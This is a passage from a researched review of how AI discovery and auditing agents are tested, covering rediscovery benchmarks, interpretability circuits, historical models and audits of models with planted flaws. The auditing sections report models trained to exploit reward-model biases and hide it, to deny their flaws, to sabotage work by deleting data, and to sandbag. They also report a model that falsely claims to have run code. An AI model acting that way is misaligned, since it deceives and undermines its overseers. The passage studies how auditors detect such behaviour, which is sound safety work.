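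This supports the view that agents neglect controls, and it doesn't depend on a faulty answer sheet. But all four agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off, and each attempted each task once. Stronger models might do much better. The judge was a compressed model, also with reasoning switched off, and nobody has yet compared its marks with human experts' marks.

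The agents also earned 83–87% of the points for novelty, but the judge compares each claim only with research from before the source study. An agent can therefore earn these points by repeating the study's own conclusion, even if that conclusion was in its model's training data. *TruthInsightBench* describes its tasks as blind only in the sense that the answers never entered the agent's workspace. The testers had also confirmed that each dataset contained at least two findings, so an answer was certain to exist, as it was for Co-Scientist's question.

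According to the paper, a high score would not show that an agent had made a genuinely new discovery, because confirming one takes new data, new experiments and independent teams.

### Newer agents

Much stronger models have appeared since Wang and colleagues ran their tests, but newer agents have also struggled with other rediscovery tasks. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), which covers ten sciences, the best agent averaged 21.5 in June 2026. The scoring differs from that of Wang and colleagues, so this result doesn't mean that agents have got worse.

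In October, *OpenFrontiers* (2026) tested models on 40 once-open research problems that people had since solved. Without web access, each model solved between zero and three. Most attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models ended within minutes, although they had three hours. When the testers made them continue, GPT-6.1-sol went from two solutions to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from zero to four. As in *ReplicationBench*, some of the low scores came from agents giving up early.

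In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to build persistence into the system. Station, their simulated research community, has six agents running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. A supervisor agent makes the others stay with a direction for at least 60 of the 300 turns. Every 50 turns, each agent must criticise its own work as an outside expert would. At the end, another agent writes a report of about 8,000 words.

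The tests used three papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Before running Station, Du and Chung divided the papers' main results into 33 smaller findings. They then gave the agents each paper's research question and the materials for experiments, but no web access. For comparison, they ran two other systems that had at least as much time for experiments: Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent directs several others, and AI Scientist-v2, an open-source system that they tried with three models. The table gives the average share of findings that each system recovered.

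| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a network trained to play a puzzle game form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Can a few patterns account for a language model's outputs? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence, remember them? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

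One of the puzzle-game paper's authors marked six of the reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic marker on 64 of 66 decisions. The automatic marking therefore seems accurate, at least for that paper.

### How much of the discovery was left?

The testers gave the agents a lot of guidance. In the language-model task, they indicated what to look for and which mathematics to use by asking whether outputs have "low-rank structure", meaning that a few underlying patterns can reproduce a large table of numbers. Every system recovered at least 86% of the findings about whether this structure exists. Station recovered only 18.5% of the findings about what the structure can be used for, such as predicting a model's response to one text from its responses to others, and the other systems recovered almost none.

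For the puzzle game, the agents received a trained network already known to form plans, which is a little like giving BACON the right two columns. Station found nearly all the results about where the plans appear inside the network, but missed that the network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agents did worst on the recurrent networks, which they had to train themselves. They often tried to improve the networks' memory, which gave them a score to work towards, instead of explaining how the networks forget.

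Station did best on a paper that Chung had co-written. The list of findings was fixed before the runs, so this doesn't mean that anyone adjusted the marking, but Chung's knowledge of the result could still have shaped the question. The paper was also the oldest of the three, published in April 2025. The models' knowledge cutoffs ranged from January 2025 to January 2026, so at least one of them may have been trained on it. Du and Chung reply that the models couldn't state most of the findings when asked directly, and that the other systems did badly with similar models. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, though partial memory could still have helped the agents choose what to test.

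The list of findings allows some variation in wording but less in method. One finding is that changing the network's internal plan changes its behavior. To get full marks, an agent has to make the change in a particular way and test it on puzzles with both a short and a long solution. An agent that showed the same thing with a different experiment could lose two of the 11 marks.

Du and Chung also tested whether the supervisor and the self-criticism helped. With both removed, Station recovered 57.9% of the findings on the puzzle-game task instead of 75.8%. That was still more than nine times what Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered, so most of Station's advantage came from something else. It might be the mixture of models or the way the agents share their work, but the experiments don't separate the two.

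Running longer may help less than Station's design suggests. After 100 of the 300 turns, Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three tasks, and the last 200 turns added only 1.5 percentage points. On the task about how one type of recurrent network forgets, the average fell from 25.9% to 7.4% over those 200 turns. The drop may be chance, since there were only three runs, or the final reports may have left out some earlier results.

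Rediscovery scores also give no credit for other questions the agents chose to study. An author of the puzzle-game paper rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that didn't overlap with its findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought they were mostly about minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is only one person's opinion, and an author may prefer questions like their own. But the ratings suggest that the scores didn't miss many original ideas in this case. They also show a weakness in how the agents choose questions, which would matter more on an open problem, where nobody has already picked the good ones.

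### When agents and people agree

Du and Chung gave Station two further tasks with no reference paper. One was about models that describe images wrongly. The testers gave the agents the distinction between errors of knowledge and errors of vision, and asked which parts of a model contributed to each and how changing those parts might help. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Human researchers had independently published a similar method after the agents' knowledge cutoffs.

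Du and Chung then tested the method on 1,000 new examples. For the same model, accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The method therefore seems to work, but it helped the model the agents studied far less than it had in their small test.

The other task was about subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. This matters for alignment because an unwanted trait might spread the same way without anyone seeing it in the data.

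Researchers usually train the student with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small adapter alongside it. The adapter's rank limits how complex a change it can make. Station's agents found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and weakly at very low or high ones. They also found that a few main directions of change in the early layers accounted for most of the effect.

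Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had reported much the same in June, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one experiment, 1% of answers mentioned wolves at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA, partly because it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The agents had no web access and their models' training text ended before June, so they can't have copied this result. Du and Chung did give them a summary of earlier work and suggest that they vary the training settings. Even with that help, the result is better evidence of ability than the match with the puzzle-game paper.

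But Du and Chung acknowledge that the main pattern disappeared in July, when follow-up work used enough data and a suitable learning rate for each rank. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison in November and explains that the earlier low-rank results were misleading because low ranks need a much higher learning rate than the one Nief and colleagues had used for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly, and the effect fell steadily as the rank rose.

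High LoRA ranks don't always prevent subliminal learning either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used ten times as many number sequences as Nief and colleagues, and a model that handles both images and text. Training raised the probability of answers showing the trait almost as much at rank 256 as at rank 8. Students trained in full, without LoRA, still produced more pictures of cats than the original model did. The two studies used different models and measures, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that subliminal learning depends on LoRA.

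The people and the agents both saw a real pattern, but neither had properly accounted for the training setting it depended on. Their agreement made the result look more reliable than it was, because both could make the same mistake. As with the U-shaped curve, an agent that ran the better experiment would have lost marks on an answer sheet based on the June paper.

Station's agents also found an effect that Du and Chung believe is new. At rank 128, the preference for cats transferred when the adapter covered only the first half of the layers, but not when it covered all of them. In follow-up tests, the share of answers naming cats rose from 4.4% to 30.2%, and the restriction also improved transfer for four other animals. This is good evidence that the effect is real under those training settings. Nobody yet knows how it depends on the learning rate or the amount of data, the two things that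 changed the earlier result.

It is also hard to say how often Station produces a finding this good. Du and Chung ran each open task once, searched the output by hand for findings that looked interesting, and reported those that were new or matched other research. They have published the agents' full records, so someone could check the remaining claims and count how many were false.

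## Do known circuits and planted flaws make good tests for alignment agents?

Some tests of alignment agents use known answers that lie inside AI models. The answer may be a circuit (the parts of a network that together carry out a task) that people have already traced, or a flaw that researchers planted during training for an agent or a human team to find. Planted flaws make better tests because the testers know what they planted, while the published account of a circuit is an interpretation that may be wrong. But the way researchers plant a flaw can help an agent find it.

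### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In 2022 they described how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, does it. The model relies mostly on attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to make later heads attend less to "John". The "name movers" then copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. A few "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

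Researchers test whether a component matters with activation patching. They run the model on a second sentence with different names, take the component's output, and insert it into the first run. If the prediction changes, the component probably contributed to it.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated these experiments with a procedure called ACDC. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that ACDC treats the network as components joined by connections. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, removing connections that the task doesn't need, and what remains is the circuit.

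To validate ACDC, its developers checked whether it recovered circuits that people had already found. One of these circuits completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections, and that these covered all five types of component in the published circuit. On the names task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers.

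ACDC is a fixed procedure that isn't trained on papers, so its results can't come from memorized answers. However, people chose the task, the sentences and the measure of success, much as BACON's developers chose its data columns. ACDC also only locates the parts of a circuit, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

Researchers have since scored newer methods against the human-found circuits, which has exposed some problems with treating those circuits as the right answer. One faster method, attribution patching, matches the published circuits better than ACDC does. Yet *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that attribution patching can miss critical interactions between components and that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour less faithfully. Another method finds circuits that are just as faithful with less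 than half as many connections. So several circuits can account for the same behaviour, though researchers usually report a single fixed one.

### An agent that explains the parts

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on the step that ACDC leaves to people, which is explaining what each component of a circuit does. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and gets the components of a published circuit and 20 example prompts. It can see which words a head attends to, translate a component's output into likely next words, and run patching experiments. In each round it analyses the latest results, proposes a few hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. Afterwards, Claude groups components with similar functions.

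The team used six published analyses, each with between 8 and 64 components. Two covered the names task in different models. The other four covered later years, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box.

GPT-5 graded the explanations. For each component, it read the agent's description and picked the closest match from the published descriptions of the circuit's groups. The agent got a point if the match was the group the human researchers had assigned that component to. The team scored the agent's groups in a similar way, and also checked whether the agent had grouped the same components together as the human researchers had.

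This marking is lenient for circuits with few groups. The circuit for later years has only two, so a random choice would be right about half the time.

The agent's explanations usually agreed fairly well with the human ones. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, whereas the agent chose its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component.

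Haklay and colleagues think the agent's research was better than its scores reflect. For one name mover head, the agent tried sentences about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't make this distinction, so the agent got no credit for testing it. This is a fair criticism of the marking, but we would expect the same scores if the extra experiments contributed little.

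### What Claude already knew

The team then asked Claude to describe the names circuit without running any experiments. In the answer they print, Claude puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, identifying each by its exact position in the network. It leaves out the two negative name movers, adds one head that isn't in the published circuit, and lists one of the 16 a second time in a wrong group. GPT-5, the grader, also remembered parts of the circuit.

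The agent's ordinary work didn't make it obvious that Claude knew most of the answer. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, though one from the simpler system used "name mover". Neither system scored perfectly on this circuit. Testers therefore can't rule out memory just because an agent makes mistakes or uses its own words.

Claude said it didn't know the published circuit for the task about objects in boxes. But it often guessed a similar account, in which the model links each object to its box, looks up the box in the question and retrieves the object. Anyone who thought about the task might guess this. Researchers have documented only a small number of circuits, and these share many kinds of component, so an agent has few plausible explanations to choose from.

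To see how much Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted the experimental results on the names task by mixing them with shuffled versions:

Result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both systems' scores fell sharply when α rose above 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence and not just reciting the paper. At lower noise levels, the scores hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible. The experiment also can't show how much memory helped Claude interpret clean results.

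### Errors in the reference answers

Some of the disagreements seem to be the human researchers' fault. They had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before, but the agent didn't find this pattern consistently. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

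The boxes circuit has a bigger problem, because its published description may be inaccurate for some heads. It puts 40 heads in one group that is supposed to fetch the correct object, but in a check on 500 examples, only 12 of them attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. One head's output pointed to a wrong object in 66% of the examples. The label may still describe the group as a whole, since the prompts list several objects and random attention would rarely land on the right one. But an agent could lose marks for describing some of these heads more accurately than the published description does.

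### Grouping heads by swapping them

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. The team separately swaps the weights that determine where each head attends and those that determine what it passes on. The distance between two heads is

d = ½(√J₁ + √J₂)

where J₁ and J₂ measure how much each swap changes the model's predictions for the next word. A grouping scores well if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1.

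| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human groups scored higher than the random ones every time, so the measure detects something real. On four of the five tasks, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to match the human ones more closely. But even the human groups scored close to zero on the colours task. Those groups may be poor, or heads may be able to do the same job in ways that aren't interchangeable.

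The measure also doesn't assess the explanations, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly without losing any marks. The team calls the measure a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### Looking for a planted flaw

A planted flaw avoids the problem of interpretation, at least in principle. In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four human teams to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it on a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The trainers first gave the model invented documents about 52 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or to recipes that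 include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The public version also exploited five biases that the trainers had left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of behaviors. This makes it a better stand-in for a model with an unwanted goal.

Three of the four human teams found the original model's objective, but people can't play the same game twice because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) solved this by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The first agent, an investigator with chat, data-search and interpretability tools, found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often fixated on an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success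 rate to 42%.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many transcripts that a person had to read.

Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test the investigator. The company took steps to avoid overfitting but acknowledges that the result may not be representative.

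A single hidden objective is also a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, planting 14 flaws in four ways. The flaws include flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The team also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

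With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the 12 extra tools raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another model writes many openings, and the target model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available, so newer agents may do better.

The agent sometimes failed to use evidence it had. When it examined models that cheated at programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, one tool showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the flaw.

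### Models with nothing planted

In *AuditBench* the agent knows that every model has a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none. The agent also gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong. Someone auditing a new model would have to decide which of the ten to believe.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test that included sound models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to review its reports. The auditor classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than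 50% for each sound model.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence got lost in the overall report among many examples of other bad behaviour. The agent had trouble drawing conclusions, as did the agents that Wang and colleagues tested on machine-learning papers.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which made this test easier. But telling them apart from the two sound models was unusually hard, because the sound models misbehaved more than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases. The agent would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released Sonnet 4.5.

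False alarms are also a problem when testing for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. One test is to give the model extra training and see whether it performs better. But Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that extra training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability.

### When the planting gives the flaw away

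Researchers can plant a flaw by training a model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. The choice strongly affects the results. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used documents and the weaker form of training against confession, the plain-text tool found the flaw in 86.6% of runs. When they used conversations and the stronger form, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

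The plain-text tool probably does well because it leads the model to reproduce the sort of document it trained on. Something similar happened with a flaw that made models praise Anthropic's researchers and nobody else. When one tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

This is answer leakage through the target model, because the tools work partly by recovering the material used to plant the flaw. A flaw that arose by itself might leave no such material. Results can also depend on details of how the flaw was planted. The tool that has a model write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the hidden objective in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's original model, but almost never worked on the public version.

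Planting a flaw can damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The original trainers had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and the models had lost some of their ability to chat. The wording of their reasoning had also become easy to distinguish from the original model's. A different training method repaired much of this damage.

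The damage doesn't always make a flaw easier to find. In a second set of 19 models, a tool for reading a model's internal activity revealed more about the flaw in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. When the team planted biases in medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. Racial bias showed more in models with high medical accuracy, while gender bias showed less in models that chatted well. These are correlations, but they mean that a success rate can't be corrected just by assuming that planted flaws are too easy to find.

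A planted flaw may also be faint, so an agent could fail because there was little to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered the smaller models released with *AuditBench* by how clearly each showed its flaw, and tested their method on seven. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, which all showed their flaws more strongly than the original model did.

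### Flaws that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that a method tested on planted flaws can work on natural ones. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its trainable weights change. If the model already has a hidden tendency to behave that way, it should learn the behaviour faster than a model without that tendency.

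This worked on the planted flaws, so the team tried it on two flaws that had arisen on their own. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When the team let 5% of the trainable weights change, Qwen reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached with full training. It did not measurably learn to lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had found no sign of.

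The result is encouraging, but other researchers had already found both natural flaws, so this too was a rediscovery test. To use the method, someone also has to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it. The team hasn't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Planted flaws let testers count what an agent misses. If an agent found three flaws in an ordinary model, nobody would know whether it had missed one or twenty, because testers know only the natural flaws that somebody has already noticed. Planting flaws also lets testers compare a flawed model with a nearly identical sound one, repeat the test many times, and invent new flaws when the old ones become well known.

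This makes planted flaws the best ground truth available for audits, but testers still don't know everything that is wrong with the model. Every model has quirks of its own, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues didn't remove the existing ones before planting theirs. An agent that reported a real but unplanted problem would get no credit for it.

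## Could a model trained only on old texts make a later discovery?

A tester can give a system only what people had written by a certain date and see whether it finds something they discovered later. Unlike a discovery in an invented world, this one is real, and if the dates are right, the system can't have read about it. Researchers were using this idea on medical papers long before anyone tried it with language models.

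### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and toes until the skin turns white. Patients tended to have unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped. The other group reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made clumping less likely. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and he found no paper suggesting it. In 1989 a small clinical trial found that fish oil helped people with the primary form of the condition tolerate cold, but not people whose symptoms came from another disease.

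Swanson's suggestion was new, and it started a field called literature-based discovery. Its programs look for two subjects that no paper connects but that share intermediate terms, such as blood viscosity. For years, developers tested these programs by having them rediscover the fish-oil link in papers from before 1986, as Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay did in 1996. This test has the same weakness as testing BACON on the laws its developers used to debug it. Developers who already knew which intermediate terms mattered could adjust the program until those terms came up. One success also doesn't show how many worthless links the program would suggest along with the good one.

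Time-slicing deals with both problems. Researchers train a program only on text from before a cutoff date, then score its predictions against what was published afterwards. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in 2019 with 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. Their program represented each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. It ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. The team trained separate versions on abstracts up to each year from 2001 onwards and took the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics.

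On average, researchers were eight times more likely to study one of these materials as a thermoelectric within five years than a random unstudied material. But many random materials are obviously unsuitable. The advantage fell to three times when the comparison included only materials with a band gap, an electronic property that good thermoelectrics usually need. One compound, CuGaTe₂, would have been in the program's top five about four years before researchers reported in 2012 that it worked well.

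This is much better evidence than rediscovering the fish oil result, because the predictions cover many cases that the developers didn't pick. The score still depends on what people chose to study, so a correct prediction that nobody followed up counts as a miss. People also supplied the property to look for, and the program only had to choose from materials already named in the abstracts.

### General relativity from the books of 1911

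Some researchers want to use the same method for discoveries that change a whole science. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, "Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"). Hassabis thinks this would be a good test of artificial general intelligence.

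The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on these papers would already have the main physical idea. It would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime and the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

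In 2026, five researchers described a more detailed version, the Einstein Test. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and assembles everything people knew before it. The system may train only on that material. The testers explain which problems troubled scientists at the time. The system can ask for experimental results, and experts supply them if scientists of the period could have obtained them. If not, the system can design an experiment, and the experts will have it carried out. To pass, the system has to reach a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

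Letting the system ask for experiments improves on giving BACON two columns of numbers, but the people who explain the problem and answer the requests already know the discovery and may reveal it. The proposers recognise this danger, and their own example shows how hard it is to avoid. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Before 1905, physicists who used the relevant formula mostly treated its altered time as a mathematical device. Einstein's achievement was partly realising that clocks really would disagree, so a question about time dilation gives away much of the answer.

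The test is also very expensive, since each new breakthrough requires a new training run. A failure would reveal little, because a capable system could easily fail, just as most of the best physicists didn't discover relativity. If 5% of capable systems would pass and no incapable ones would, a tester who thought a system had a 20% chance of being capable would still put the chance at about 19% after a failure. A pass would be extremely strong evidence of capability if no later knowledge had leaked into the training data.

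### Models from 1900 and 1930

People have so far built only small historical models. The table shows how much text four of them trained on.

| Model | Text from before | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1900 | 2.9 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 40 billion |
| talkie | 1931 | 260 billion |

Mr. Chatterbox, a model trained on 28,035 Victorian books from the British Library, is weak, according to *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026). For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

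Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt at a historical discovery with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hla gave it extra training on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. According to the notes for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model received evidence for things that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and had to reason about why its physics failed. This version's score on Hla's physics evaluation peaked at 0.58 during training. Choosing the peak favours a lucky score, and Hla lists a later version as better.

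According to Zhang, the model occasionally gave an intriguing answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It often imitated the language of old physics without following the connections between the phenomena. Even its good answer may have been an old phrase applied to a different problem, since the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays in the late 1890s as many independent pulses in the ether.

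Hla's prompts also helped the model a lot by pointing it to the observations that would overturn existing theories. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling observations and didn't know which few would do so. For general relativity, Hla even supplied Einstein's thought experiment, in which a person in an accelerating lift can't tell the acceleration from gravity.

Some later text may also have reached the model. Hla describes the base of the version trained on contradictions as 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. But in the notes for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard 22-billion-token base includes some text from after 1900, and starts again from a stricter one. Hla also trained *GPT-1905* on text that covered Planck's early work on radiation and Lorentz's theory of the electron. That model would be a fairer starting point for testing whether a model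 can discover special relativity, because its cutoff falls just before Einstein's 1905 papers.

The largest of the four models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest in *Introducing talkie* asking it to come up with inventions that came after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter (1935), Turing's mathematical description of a computing machine (1936) and xerography (1942). They released the model in April 2026 without results from such tests.

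The closest result to a later discovery that Levine and colleagues report comes from a programming test. They showed historical models of various sizes a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger ones did better, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. Small edits of this kind also produced much of AM's mathematics.

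Later knowledge leaked into Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, although they call historical models "contamination-free by construction". Old books can be misdated in a catalogue or contain modern introductions and footnotes. The team filtered the collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie could still discuss Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version has picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later knowledge could also enter during conversation training, because the team used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to write practice chats with it.

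Scanning errors make the shortage of text worse. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. The team also used text from the web to train a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half the gap on knowledge questions.

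### The jump that Zahavy says is missing

A stronger historical model might still fail if language models lack an ability that discovery needs. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that they do lack one, using the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction works out a rule from many cases and results. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly improving at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new basic assumptions.

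Zahavy's argument uses general relativity as its example. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and might well have accounted for the drift with an extra planet rather than curved space. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new assumptions either, because it has to start from them. Einstein found them by imagining what someone falling off a roof would feel. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need something similar, such as a simulated physical world where it could act and observe the results.

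Zahavy argues convincingly that fitting data wasn't enough, but that doesn't establish the claim about what language models can never do. Einstein's recollection shows one way of reaching the idea. It doesn't show that every way requires physical sensation, any more than Kepler's interest in musical harmony shows that Kepler's law requires music. The literature also contained a clue, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance and the new physics of electricity and magnetism did not allow that. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly notice such a conflict, and could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Hla's experiment can't settle the question, because the small model failed even with the lift example in its prompt, so it apparently couldn't do the part that Zahavy thinks stronger models can do.

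Zahavy also cites a 2025 study by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's laws, then tried to recover the law of gravity it had learned. According to Zhang, the model had learned a different wrong law for each planetary system. This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't require a correct theory. It is weaker evidence about models that can reason about their own hypotheses and run experiments, as GPT-6 did in Huang and colleagues' test with altered laws.

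The evidence hardest to reconcile with Zahavy's argument comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it was still combining ideas from the literature. Zahavy could reply that Erdős had already supplied the question, whereas nobody had asked Einstein for a new theory of gravity. Zahavy's proposal about simulated worlds applies only to the physical sciences, but the paper describes the need for a jump as universal, so the mathematical result is still relevant. If a new abstraction in a proof counts as a jump, language models can make at least small ones.

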